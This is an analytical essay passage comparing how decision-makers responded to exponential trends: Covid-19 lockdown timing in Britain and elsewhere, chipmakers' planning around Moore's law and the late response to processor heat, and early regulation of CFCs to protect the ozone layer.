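Hallett concluded that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. The calculation assumes a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that the figure comes from modelling by Ferguson's team at Imperial.

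The 48% reduction in deaths from locking down a week earlier is smaller than the growth rate alone would suggest. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows fivefold in a week, so locking down seven days sooner might have prevented about 80% of the deaths. If deaths are proportional to the number of people infected when the lockdown starts, a 48% reduction means that the epidemic only about doubled that week. This is plausible, since many people had started staying at home after the advice of 16 March.

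Infections were still rising for part of the week after 16 March, and a lockdown would have slowed them further, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the details of the model. The size of the effect is less certain. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdowns, argued in February 2026 that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact. They are right that nobody can observe what would have happened, and "approximately 23,000" sounds more certain than any such estimate can be.

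*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) questions whether countries needed full stay-at-home orders to reverse a wave of infections. Simon Wood, a statistician at Edinburgh, had earlier worked backwards from the dates of deaths and argued that new fatal infections in Britain were probably already falling before the lockdown began. If so, the order contributed less to the decline, and imposing it earlier would have saved fewer people than the Inquiry thinks. There would still be a case for acting sooner, because if the milder measures of 16 March were enough to stop the growth, the same measures a week or two earlier would have stopped it at a much lower level. Hallett thinks a lockdown might conceivably have been unnecessary if those measures had come earlier, but she rejects the claim that ministers were wrong to impose one on 23 March.

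Wood and colleagues also object to the cost. They subtract the deaths that occurred from the half a million in the early projections and get at most about 300,000 lives saved, or 3 million years of life at ten years each. They compare this with at least £1 trillion in extra borrowing and lost output, which works out at over £300,000 per year of life, more than ten times what the NHS normally pays for a new treatment. They also warn that economic damage shortens lives. They estimate that the British population lost 9–12 million years of life to the widening gap in life expectancy between rich and poor areas after the 2008 financial crisis, although it is hard to say how much of this the crisis caused.

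Those sums compare the whole British response with doing very little. On timing, a government that is going to suppress an epidemic anyway gains little by waiting. Ten years for each of 23,000 people is 230,000 years of life, worth about £7 billion at the usual NHS threshold of £30,000 a year. British output in April 2020 was about a quarter below its February level, a loss of about £10 billion a week. So if locking down earlier had simply added a week to the lockdown, its costs and benefits would have been similar by this standard. If it had moved the lockdown forward without lengthening it, or had shortened it, as Hallett thinks possible, saving those lives would have cost nothing extra.

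In its March 2026 response to the Inquiry, the UK government accepted that its predecessor had failed to respond quickly enough and broadly agreed with the 19 recommendations (UK Government, 2026). It cited a revised crisis handbook and new operational plans for emergencies such as pandemics, which set out who meets and how they decide. Hallett's summary of the recommendations covers scientific advice, decision-making structures, communication and parliamentary scrutiny, but doesn't mention a trigger, such as a number of hospital admissions at which a government would have to act or publicly explain why not.

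### Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand

On 31 December 2019, when Wuhan announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases, Taiwanese officials started boarding flights from the city to check passengers for symptoms. Taiwan activated its epidemic command centre on 20 January, a day before it confirmed its first case. By early February it had closed its borders to most visitors from China, started rationing masks, and linked travel records to health insurance files so that doctors could see which patients had been in Wuhan. In 2020 it recorded seven COVID-19 deaths and had no national lockdown.

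SARS had killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and the command centre was one result. In South Korea, MERS, another coronavirus disease, infected 186 people in 2015 and killed 38. The country then created a fast route for approving tests in an emergency and gave investigators legal access to phone and payment records. On 27 January 2020, with four known cases, Korean officials called in the makers of medical tests and promised quick approval. They approved the first test a week later. When a large outbreak began in the city of Daegu in February, the country could test on a scale that Britain could not, and it brought the outbreak under control without a national stay-at-home order. A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) cites South Korea as its example of how early testing and isolation of contacts can break chains of transmission.

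New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS or MERS, but on 23 March its prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced that a lockdown would begin within 48 hours. She told the public that the country had 102 cases, as Italy once had, and that cases would double every five days if the virus took hold. This is a clear example of acting on a trend. Ardern used the same five-day estimate that misled Britain, but the exact doubling time made little difference to a government prepared to act at a hundred cases.

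The table shows how many cases some countries had confirmed when their national lockdowns began. Pellis and colleagues give the figures for Italy, India and South Africa.

| Country | Start of lockdown (March 2020) | Confirmed cases | Cases per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 9 | 7,375 | 120 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 6,650 | 100 |
| India | 24 | 434 | 0.3 |
| New Zealand | 25 | 205 | 40 |
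| South Africa | 27 | 927 | 16 |

Hospital capacity depends roughly on population, so the last column is the fairer comparison, and New Zealand looks less exceptional there. It had 40% of Britain's cases per head, a difference of 1.3 doublings, or about four days when cases double every three days. Even a few days can separate a well-known success from a well-known failure at that growth rate, and the true gap was wider because Britain by then was testing few people outside hospital.

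### India's early lockdown

By cases per head, India locked down more than eight doublings before Britain, or about 25 days earlier in its epidemic. Limited testing must have hidden many infections, but even if India undercounted tenfold relative to Britain, the gap would still be 15 days. Soon afterwards, Pellis and colleagues wrote that such early action might have substantially improved India's and South Africa's chances of containing the virus, whatever the social harm.

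COVID-19 kept spreading in India during the lockdown. Known cases doubled every eight days on average, reaching about 180,000 by the end of May. This was much slower than in Europe before its lockdowns, and it gave hospitals time to prepare. But cases were still growing when the government began lifting the restrictions, and the first wave peaked in September.

India's lockdown did enormous harm. The prime minister, Narendra Modi, gave nearly 1.4 billion people about four hours' notice. Millions of migrant workers lost their jobs and lodgings at once, and many set out to walk home to their villages. The economy was about a quarter smaller in April to June 2020 than a year before. UNICEF estimated that disrupted services led to about 150,000 additional child deaths and 60,000 additional stillbirths in India, and associated much of this with the lockdown period. In 2020, the Indian government's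 own estimate was that the lockdown had prevented about 80,000 COVID-19 deaths.

These are all modelled figures, and some of the disruption would have happened without a lockdown because frightened people avoided clinics. But they show why the formula for the latest safe moment doesn't imply that acting much earlier is better. If people cannot sustain a measure, it may end before anything is ready to replace it. Taiwan and South Korea could keep testing and tracing for a year, but a country where many people live on each day's wages could not stay locked down that long.

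### Experience, powers, tests and borders

Experience with SARS and MERS clearly helped in Taiwan and South Korea, where it led to new offices and laws. But it does not fully explain the difference between East Asia and Europe. New Zealand acted early without that experience, and Canada, where SARS killed 44 people in 2003, responded to COVID-19 much more like a European country than like Taiwan. Experience seems to matter when a government turns it into offices and laws that still exist when the next epidemic comes.

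Legal powers explain less of the difference between governments, and Britain did not delay its lockdown for lack of them. Hallett notes that existing public health legislation allowed ministers to act rapidly, although it led to confusion and weak parliamentary scrutiny. South Korea's laws helped because they allowed the tracing of individual contacts, which reduced the need for orders affecting everyone.

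Testing probably made more difference than either, because it shortens the response delay and gives a government something to do that costs far less than closing the country. In the data that Pellis and colleagues used, people in Singapore went into hospital on average 2.6 days after symptoms began, compared with 5.1 days in Britain. If an epidemic doubles every three days, seeing it two and a half days sooner means it is a little over half the size. Britain had little testing in early 2020. Public Health England, the agency responsible, had a budget of £287 million for 2019/20, and the government later allocated £37 billion to a test and trace service, according to Hallett.

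Geography's role is harder to judge. Taiwan and New Zealand are islands and South Korea's only land border is closed, but Britain is mostly an island too. Ferguson estimated in early February that if Britain and the European Union had together stopped travel to and from China, the epidemic might have started three weeks later. Three weeks is seven doublings, a large gain if the country had used the time to build up testing. Vietnam has a long land border with China and still contained the virus in early 2020. In mid-February, with 16 known cases nationwide, it sealed off a commune of about 10,000 people.

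These factors interact, and a handful of countries is too few to separate their effects. Preparation probably made acting early less disruptive. When Taiwanese officials boarded a plane on 31 December, they risked some inconvenience to passengers if the disease turned out to be nothing serious. By March the British government had only very disruptive options left, so it wanted to be surer before choosing one, and infections doubled every few days while it deliberated. India and New Zealand show that a government can accept severe disruption early if its leaders are willing, but none of these four factors fully explains that willingness.

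### The second wave as a test of experience

By September 2020, Britain had six months of its own experience to draw on. Its scientists understood the virus much better, it was testing hundreds of thousands of people a day, and ministers had seen the harm delay could do. Cases were also growing more slowly. If cases double every seven days and the response delay is nine days, a government can wait until cases reach about 41% of the level it wants to avoid, compared with an eighth in March.

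The warning was also unusually public. On 21 September Vallance and Whitty appeared on television with a chart in which daily cases doubled every week, from about 3,000 to almost 50,000 by mid-October. Vallance said this was an illustration, not a prediction, and that such growth could lead to more than 200 deaths a day by mid-November. Critics accused the two men of scaremongering, and reported cases in mid-October were only about a third of the number on the chart, but deaths passed 200 a day before the end of October.

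The advisers had by then recommended considering a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections down. The government in London chose weaker measures, including a limit of six people at gatherings and a system of local tiers. It then imposed a second national lockdown in England on 5 November. Hallett calls the repetition of the spring's failings "inexcusable". She thinks a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, or perhaps avoided it.

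The four UK governments had been through the same first wave and received much the same scientific advice, but they then acted at different times. The Welsh government heard on 5 October that it needed further restrictions and began a two-week "firebreak" 18 days later. Northern Ireland's ministers, divided along party lines, introduced four weeks of restrictions when their advisers wanted six. They later let the restrictions lapse for a week, and cases rose by 25%. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly, and the Inquiry credits these with slowing growth and sparing the country a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Local conditions also differed, so better decisions do not explain all of the differences.

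In December 2020, all four UK governments delayed for a third time, despite their experience of the first two delays. The faster-spreading Alpha variant was driving cases up, but they kept their plans to relax the rules for Christmas until infections had reached critical levels. New lockdowns followed in January 2021.

Ignorance of exponential growth does not explain these later delays well, because ministers had heard about it for months and had a recent example. They had also learned how much harm a lockdown does, and in September that harm was certain while the wave was still a forecast. The governments did better in spring 2021, when the Delta variant appeared and they postponed planned relaxations to give more people time to be vaccinated. That decision extended existing restrictions by a few weeks rather than adding new ones, and everyone could see what the extra time was for.

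## How did chipmakers plan around Moore's law, and which limit did they see late?

Unlike governments facing COVID-19, chipmakers wanted their exponential trend to continue, because every doubling in the number of components on a chip gave them something better or cheaper to sell. They planned around this trend, known as Moore's law, for decades and published targets up to 15 years ahead. They were slower to respond to the rise in the heat that each square centimetre of a processor gives off. Engineers had known the underlying physics since 1974, and in 1999 Intel's researchers projected that the heat would soon be unmanageable, but Intel kept designing processors for ever higher speeds until 2004.

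### Moore's forecast

In 1965 Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975. Each point was the number of components on a chip that gave the lowest cost per component. Most of these components were transistors, which are tiny electrical switches.

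Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained why the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components per chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also makes a defect more likely, and one defect can ruin the whole chip. In 1965 the lowest-cost number was about 50 components. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975.

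Moore was forecasting the number of components per chip that would make each component cheapest, not the largest number that anyone could fit. This gave companies a reason to follow the trend whether or not they had heard of it, since a firm that stayed at 50 components per chip would soon have higher costs than its rivals. According to the Computer History Museum, Moore originally meant the forecast to interest customers in Fairchild's more complex chips.

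Ten years later, the annual doubling had held. Moore (1975), by then at Intel, split the growth since 1959 into three factors in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Chip area had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had fit 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these accounted for 640-fold growth out of a total of about 65,000-fold. The remaining factor of 100 came from what he called cleverness, mainly wasting less space between components.

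Moore saw no early limit to larger chips or finer lines, but he thought cleverer design could contribute at most another factor of four. Without cleverer design, the number of components on a chip would have doubled about every 20 months since 1959. He predicted that by 1980 it would double about every two years. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, calculated that the number of transistors on Intel's leading processors had doubled every 1.96 years since the first in 1971. Moore foresaw the slowdown by working out which causes of the growth were nearly used up, which a straight line on a logarithmic scale could not have shown him.

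### Dated targets and red bricks

Chipmakers have to plan unusually far ahead. In 2001, a new factory took about two years and more than $1.5 billion to build (Corcoran, 2001). It was useless without machines, materials and design software from many other companies, which needed years to develop them and had to finish at about the same time.

In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, coordinated a shared roadmap, and new versions followed in 1994 and 1997. The roadmap then became international, with sponsors in five regions. The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS, 2001) describes the American versions as 15-year outlooks that gave suppliers guidance and researchers clear targets. By 2010 more than 1,000 people were working on each edition, according to *The Technology Roadmap* (Kahng, 2010). Andrew Kahng, an engineer at the University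 of California, San Diego, helped write the industry roadmap.

The roadmap's tables listed what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve in each future year. If nobody knew how to meet a requirement, the contributors coloured its cell red, and engineers called such cells "red bricks". Kahng (2002) also defined a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars in research and development. Suppliers could see from a red cell what chipmakers would need and when.

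One red brick was the gate insulator, the thin layer between a transistor's control electrode (its gate) and the silicon below. It had to become thinner as transistors shrank, but electrons leak through a layer only a few atoms thick. Semiconductor Digest reported that the 2001 roadmap called for an equivalent thickness of 0.8–1.3 nanometres in 2005, with red cells from that year on unless someone developed a suitable new material. According to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an essay on the limits of chip scaling, engineers at Intel and elsewhere had been working on replacements since the mid-1990s, and Intel launched chips with one in 2007. That was two years after the date in the roadmap, but chipmakers had acted on the warning by starting the search about a decade before the old material failed.

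The dates were less reliable. In 1999 the roadmap's contributors wrote of a "Red Brick Wall" that could block further shrinking by 2005. Two years later they thought the industry might reach it as early as 2003, because companies were shrinking transistors faster than planned. Doering, a Texas Instruments engineer who worked on the roadmap, said in Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* that the industry had solved a few of the problems that made up the wall. Most remained, and the contributors had postponed some by a year or more. Transistors kept shrinking well past 2005.

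### Did the forecast fulfil itself?

Moore's law may have held partly because people planned around it. If a toolmaker expects chipmakers to need finer lines in two years, it develops a machine that can print them, which lets chipmakers stay on schedule. A chipmaker that doubts the trend still has to keep up, because its competitors will. Moore came to call the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Kahng describes the roadmap as an "enabling mechanism" for it that keeps many industries in step.

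Belief in Moore's law was probably not the main cause of the trend. The number of components on a chip had been doubling for more than three decades before the first roadmap, at first every year and then, as Moore foresaw, every two years. Doubling slowed because one source of growth ran out, even though everyone in the industry was used to the annual pace. Smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster, so companies would have had reason to make them without a shared forecast.

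Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, is a better test. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. The same companies set targets for clock speed in the same roadmap, and Intel spent heavily to reach higher speeds. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reproduces the targets from the 2001 edition. The table compares them with the speed of Intel's top new desktop processor in each year.

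| Year | Roadmap target | Intel's top new desktop processor |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | 2.0 GHz |
| 2003 | 3.1 GHz | 3.2 GHz |
| 2005 | 5.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 3.0 GHz |

Intel's clock speeds were ahead of the targets until 2003 and then stopped rising, while transistor counts kept growing. Shared belief and heavy investment therefore cannot sustain a trend past a physical limit. They may still have affected how fast transistors shrank while shrinking was possible, perhaps by ensuring that no single missing machine delayed the whole industry. We can't know how large this effect was, because we can't observe how the 1990s would have gone without a roadmap.

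### Why smaller transistors once stayed cool

In 1965, Moore asked whether anyone could remove the heat from tens of thousands of components on one chip, and answered that shrinking them would allow higher speeds at the same power per unit area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out the rules for this shrinking in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Engineers now call the rules Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard.

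The power a circuit uses in switching is proportional to

P = C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose designers divide every dimension of the circuit by κ, and the voltage as well. The capacitance also falls by a factor of κ, and the circuit can switch κ times as fast. Power therefore changes by a factor of (1/κ) · (1/κ²) · κ, which is 1/κ². The circuit's area also shrinks by κ², so the power per unit area stays the same.

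Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by making transistors of two sizes, with κ equal to 5, and the smaller ones behaved almost exactly as predicted. In a typical generation of chips, which takes two or three years, κ is about 1.4, so designers who followed the rules could fit twice as many transistors into the same area and run them about 40% faster without producing more heat.

But the rules work only while the voltage keeps falling, and leakage current eventually prevented that. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold a small current still leaks through, and it shrinks exponentially as the gate voltage falls further. The rate depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. In an example from *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999), the leakage changes tenfold for every 80 millivolts at 30°C. When designers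 lower the supply voltage, they also have to lower the threshold to keep the transistor fast, and each 80 millivolts they take off the threshold then multiplies the leakage by ten.

Dennard and colleagues pointed out this exception in 1974 and called it a particular concern for memory chips. It mattered little for other chips while thresholds were around 2 volts. By the late 1990s they had fallen to about 0.45 volts, and Borkar projected that a chip's leakage power would grow about fivefold with each generation. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explain in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the supply voltage has fallen slowly, if at all, since transistors reached the 130-nanometre generation in the early 2000s. If the voltage stays fixed, the next generation of a processor uses the same power in half the area, so the heat per square centimetre doubles.

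Both leakage and fast clocks caused the heat. Horowitz and colleagues found that power per unit area had already risen about 30-fold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, mainly because designers had doubled clock speeds each generation, while Dennard's rules allowed an increase of only 40%. Designers could have chosen slower clocks at any time, but leakage took away the easiest way to offset the extra power that fast clocks used.

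### Hot plates and nuclear reactors

In a 1999 article, Shekhar Borkar, who ran Intel's circuit research, extended the company's trends to 2010. If those trends continued, a 100-watt processor in 1999 would be followed by one using about 2,000 watts in 2010, or 10,000 watts if designers could not lower the voltage. Chips already gave off more heat per square centimetre than a kitchen hot plate. Borkar thought that 100 to 200 watts was a practical range and that designers would have to limit chip size to stay within it.

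Borkar's lower projection implies a doubling time of about two and a half years. If the limit is 200 watts and a new processor takes about four years from first design to sale, designers have to change their approach when processors use about 66 watts. By his figures, processors had already passed that level when his article appeared.

Pollack, another Intel researcher, gave the best-known version of the warning in the same year. His *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies* plotted the heat from Intel's processors on a logarithmic scale, with marks for a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. He expected power per unit area to rise by 30–80% per generation and concluded that "business-as-usual won't work".

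As an alternative, Pollack suggested putting two simpler processors, now called cores, side by side on one chip. A more complex processor took up two to three times as much area as its predecessor but was only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Two cores could do nearly twice the work in twice the area, provided the work could be split between them. Horowitz and colleagues add that each core can run more slowly and so use less energy for each operation.

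Pat Gelsinger, the chief technology officer of Intel's processor group, presented the warning at the industry's main design conference in February 2001. He had told journalists the week before that by 2010, chips built in the usual way would have "thermal densities that are greater than a nuclear reactor", according to IT World Canada's *Intel sees a roadblock ahead*. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported this as chips becoming as hot as reactors, but he was comparing power per unit area, not temperature.

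In his paper, Gelsinger proposed several processors per chip, larger on-chip memories and special-purpose circuits. He also forecast that processors in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. Clock speeds were then about 1 GHz, so his forecast extended the old trend of doubling every two years for another nine years. He evidently expected engineers to solve the heat problem without giving up speed. In 2010 Intel sold a desktop processor that had 1.17 billion transistors and six cores and ran at 3.3 GHz.

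### Tejas

Intel kept competing on clock speed for three years after Gelsinger's speech. In December 2001 it presented a new transistor design that was supposed to solve the problems of both power consumption and heat, according to eWeek's *Intel Clears Transistor Design Barriers* (2001). When the design conference met again, The New York Times (2002) compared Moore's law to a drag race and expected desktop computers to get faster at an accelerating rate. Intel's main processor, the Pentium 4, did less work in each step so that it could take more steps per second, and Intel hoped the design would eventually reach 10 GHz.

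The Prescott version of the Pentium 4 came out in February 2004 and ran very hot. In May, Intel cancelled Prescott's planned successor, Tejas, along with a related server processor, and moved its engineers to chips with two cores. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported that this brought dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months, and attributed the decision to trouble with power consumption and with making high-frequency chips in Intel's new 90-nanometre process. IT World Canada reported that an Intel spokesman denied any engineering difficulties and said the change made more business sense. The denial is hard to believe in full, given what Intel's own researchers had published. In October, Intel also gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4.

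The industry then changed quickly. Intel expected more than half of new personal computers to have several cores in 2006, according to CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*. Intel could move this fast because its researchers had been studying multicore chips for at least five years.

Intel's researchers acted on the warning, and some products followed, including an efficient laptop processor in 2003. But Intel made the most costly decision, to abandon its main line of desktop processors, only after customers had seen the problem in Prescott. By then the harm was forcing the decision, so it does not count as acting on the trend. The projected 2,000-watt processor never appeared, but only partly because people heeded the forecast. Nobody could have sold such a chip, so the trend would have stopped anyway.

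### Why Intel kept to the old plan

Exponential growth bias cannot explain the delay, because Intel's engineers plotted the growth on a logarithmic scale, extended it correctly and published the result. They also knew what was causing the growth.

Chipmakers had more reason for confidence than is obvious now, because the industry had survived a similar crisis in the 1980s. Chips had begun to use too much power, and manufacturers switched to a circuit type called CMOS, which used about a tenth as much power. Horowitz and colleagues write that designers had counted for 30 years on better technology to rescue them. As late as 2005, the slides for a keynote at a processor conference, *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, described power challenges as "neither new nor fundamental".

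Pessimistic forecasts also had a bad record. Gelsinger recalled that in 1989 Intel had predicted that a processor in 2000 would run at over 250 MHz, which seemed bold at the time. The actual chips were several times faster. After that, extrapolating clock speed again probably looked safer than predicting that it would stop rising.

Engineers could have seen a flaw in the comparison with the 1980s. CMOS dated from 1963, so when the earlier technology became too hot, its replacement already existed and needed only wider use. Nothing similar was available in 2001. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* quotes the 1995 edition of a standard textbook, according to which no new technology seemed to be "around the corner" this time. The new gate insulator of 2007 stopped one kind of leakage but did not remove the threshold problem that Dennard and colleagues had described.

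Commercial reasons probably mattered at least as much. A higher clock speed made existing programs run faster and was easy to advertise, whereas software companies would have to rewrite programs that used only one core before they could benefit from a second. IBM put two cores on a server chip in 2001, but servers handle many separate requests at once, so they can use extra cores immediately. Intel also had to commit to designs years before it sold them, and if it had stopped pursuing higher clock speeds too early, it would have lost customers to rivals such as AMD.

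The same people therefore had very different incentives to act on the two trends. A company that believed Moore's law invested in smaller transistors and made money if it was right, while one that believed the heat projections had to abandon its best-selling design and persuade its customers to want something else. In this respect, the heat projections resemble warnings about epidemics or pollution much more than Moore's law does, although the harm from delay was mostly wasted development work and lost sales.

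### After Dennard scaling

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips with more and more transistors would have melted. This is right about the twentieth century, but transistor counts kept growing for many years after voltages stopped falling. Designers managed this by holding clock speeds nearly constant, adding cores and switching off unused parts of the chip. Transistor counts then became a poorer guide to how much faster a given program would run.

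Transistors have also become harder to shrink. The last edition of the international roadmap appeared in 2016. By then only a few companies could still afford to make the most advanced chips, so there was less need for a public plan to coordinate them. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, took a broader view of computing. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, which revisits forecasts from late 2021, finds that several items on the newer roadmap are significantly late. One explanation is that manufacturers now gain more from packaging several chips together and from designing circuits and manufacturing processes jointly, so they have less need to place transistors closer together.

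TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process, whose name no longer refers to any dimension, in late 2025. It advertises about 15% higher density than the process it introduced two years earlier. At that rate, density would double in about ten years instead of two. That is probably too pessimistic a forecast, because TSMC changed the type of transistor in this generation and much of the benefit was lower power consumption.

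Cost is the more important question, because Moore's forecast was about the cheapest way to make a component. Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". When density rises by 15%, each transistor becomes cheaper only if the price of a finished silicon wafer rises by less than 15%. TSMC does not publish its prices, but trade press estimates of the increase range from about 10% to 50%. The newest transistors may therefore be slightly cheaper than the previous generation or considerably more expensive. In either case, the steep fall in cost that paid for earlier generations has ended.

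The next large gain in density may come from stacking transistors on top of each other. SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC has built a working logic gate this way. Moore was optimistic about heat in 1965 because chips are flat, so every component is close to a surface where it can be cooled. Stacking makes chips less flat, so heat will be harder to remove.

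## Why did governments act on projections of ozone loss?

Intel gave up on ever faster processors only after heat had become a problem for its customers. Governments acted earlier against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in spray cans and refrigerators. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. In September 1987 two dozen countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs, two weeks before scientists announced strong evidence that the gases were destroying ozone over Antarctica. These governments acted on projections partly because doing so cost little. Even so, they acted too late to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole, which no model had predicted.

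### How a spray can destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, about 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed harmless because they don't burn, poison people or react with many other substances. By 1968 Americans were buying 2.3 billion CFC-powered spray cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

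In the early 1970s the British chemist James Lovelock found one of the gases, CFC-11, in every air sample from a voyage between England and Antarctica. The air held roughly as much of it as industry had ever made. Rowland and Mario Molina, a postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory at Irvine, California, set out to learn where it would end up (Rowland, 1995, *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*). Gases usually leave the lower atmosphere in one of three ways. Sunlight breaks up coloured ones, rain washes out soluble ones, and oxidation destroys nearly all those with bonds between carbon and hydrogen. CFC-11 is colourless, barely dissolves in water and contains no hydrogen, so none of these processes removes it.

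A CFC molecule drifts around until it happens to rise to 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone, where ultraviolet light splits it and releases chlorine atoms. Few molecules are that high at any one time, so the average one lasts for decades. In 1995, the best estimates of average lifetime were 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, the two main CFCs. Both fell within the ranges that Molina and Rowland had calculated two decades earlier.

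A free chlorine atom then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up an oxygen atom that could have formed another ozone molecule, and it frees the chlorine to start again. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a stable compound that sinks and rains out. A million tonnes of CFCs a year could therefore threaten the ozone layer around the whole planet.

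### Why constant emissions were not safe

A long-lived gas behaves like water in a bath with a very small drain. If S is the amount in the air, E the amount emitted each year and τ the average lifetime, then S changes each year by

E − S/τ

In 1974 the atmosphere held about five years' worth of CFC production. Suppose that production is 1 unit a year, all of which escapes, and that the gas lasts 100 years on average. The stock is then 5 units, and only 0.05 units break down each year, one-twentieth of the amount added. The table shows how the stock changes under different policies.

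| Emissions from now on | Stock after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fall by half and stay there | 15 | 23 | 33 |
| Stay constant | 26 | 42 | 65 |
| Grow by 3% a year | 37 | 99 | 478 |

With constant emissions, the stock rises until removal matches emissions, at E · τ, or 100 units, which is 20 times the starting level. Molina and Rowland, who allowed for a range of lifetimes, expected 10 to 30 times. If emissions were halved, the stock would still grow more than sixfold in a century, and holding it at 5 units would take a 95% cut. By the mid-1980s the stock was larger relative to annual emissions, so a smaller cut would hold it steady, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put that cut at about 85%.

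Measured concentrations of CFC-11 kept rising after world CFC production stopped growing. Production stayed at about a million tonnes a year from 1974 to 1990, according to the American Institute of Physics. Rowland's figures for CFC-11 in the northern hemisphere are 70 parts per trillion in 1971, 170 in 1979 and 250 in 1987, which is a rise of about 10 parts per trillion a year between 1979 and 1987.

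CFC production grew exponentially before 1974. American output of fluorocarbons rose by 8.7% a year from 1961 to 1971, doubling in just over eight years. World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 grew faster, from about 150,000 tonnes in 1960 to more than 800,000 in 1974, doubling roughly every six years. When output doubles at a steady rate, about half of everything ever made dates from the last doubling time. So about half of the CFCs made by 1974 were less than about six years old.

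### The aerosol ban

Molina and Rowland published their calculation in June 1974. According to the 1995 Nobel Prize press release, they had found that unchanged use of CFCs would deplete the ozone layer by many percent after some decades. Because this result did not depend on further growth, anyone who doubted that CFC sales would keep doubling still had to explain why the existing level of sales was acceptable.

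Manufacturers replied that the theory was untested. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 that it would stop making the compounds if reputable evidence showed they were hazardous. The industry also argued that waiting a few years for more research would do the ozone layer very little harm. Little ozone would be lost during those years, but five more years at 1974 rates would nearly double the amount of CFCs in the atmosphere, and most of it would still be there half a century later.

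In 1975, balloon samples of stratospheric air showed that CFC-11 thinned out with height as the two chemists had predicted. The US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory in 1976 but thought the government could wait up to two years before regulating. By then many Americans had stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and one large manufacturer, S. C. Johnson, had stopped using them in 1975. In 1977 Congress let the EPA regulate anything it could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere, so the agency did not have to prove damage first. The ban on nonessential aerosols took effect the next year, and Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar ones.

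The American response to this warning counts as action under the three-part test used for COVID-19 and computer chips, though Americans gave up little. Sprays accounted for about half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could switch to cheaper propellants, pumps or roll-on sticks. Refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam had no easy alternatives, and the government did not restrict them.

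### How the warning lost its force

In 1980 the EPA proposed to limit all remaining uses of CFCs. Producers and their customers founded a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan, and the Reagan administration shelved it after taking office in 1981. Estimates of ozone loss were also shrinking. The National Academy of Sciences published four in eight years, each for the eventual loss if emissions stayed roughly constant.

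| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed because chemists kept remeasuring the reactions in the models and found that some were several times faster or slower than they had thought. The basic mechanism stayed the same, but to an official in 1984 the danger appeared to have fallen by three-quarters in five years.

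World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 also fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982, first because of the loss of the American spray market and then because of a recession. Extrapolations of the growth of the 1960s now looked wrong, although the growth had stopped partly because people had heeded the warning. DuPont had spent some $15 million looking for substitutes, but it wound down the search around 1980 because nobody would pay several times as much for a replacement that no law required.

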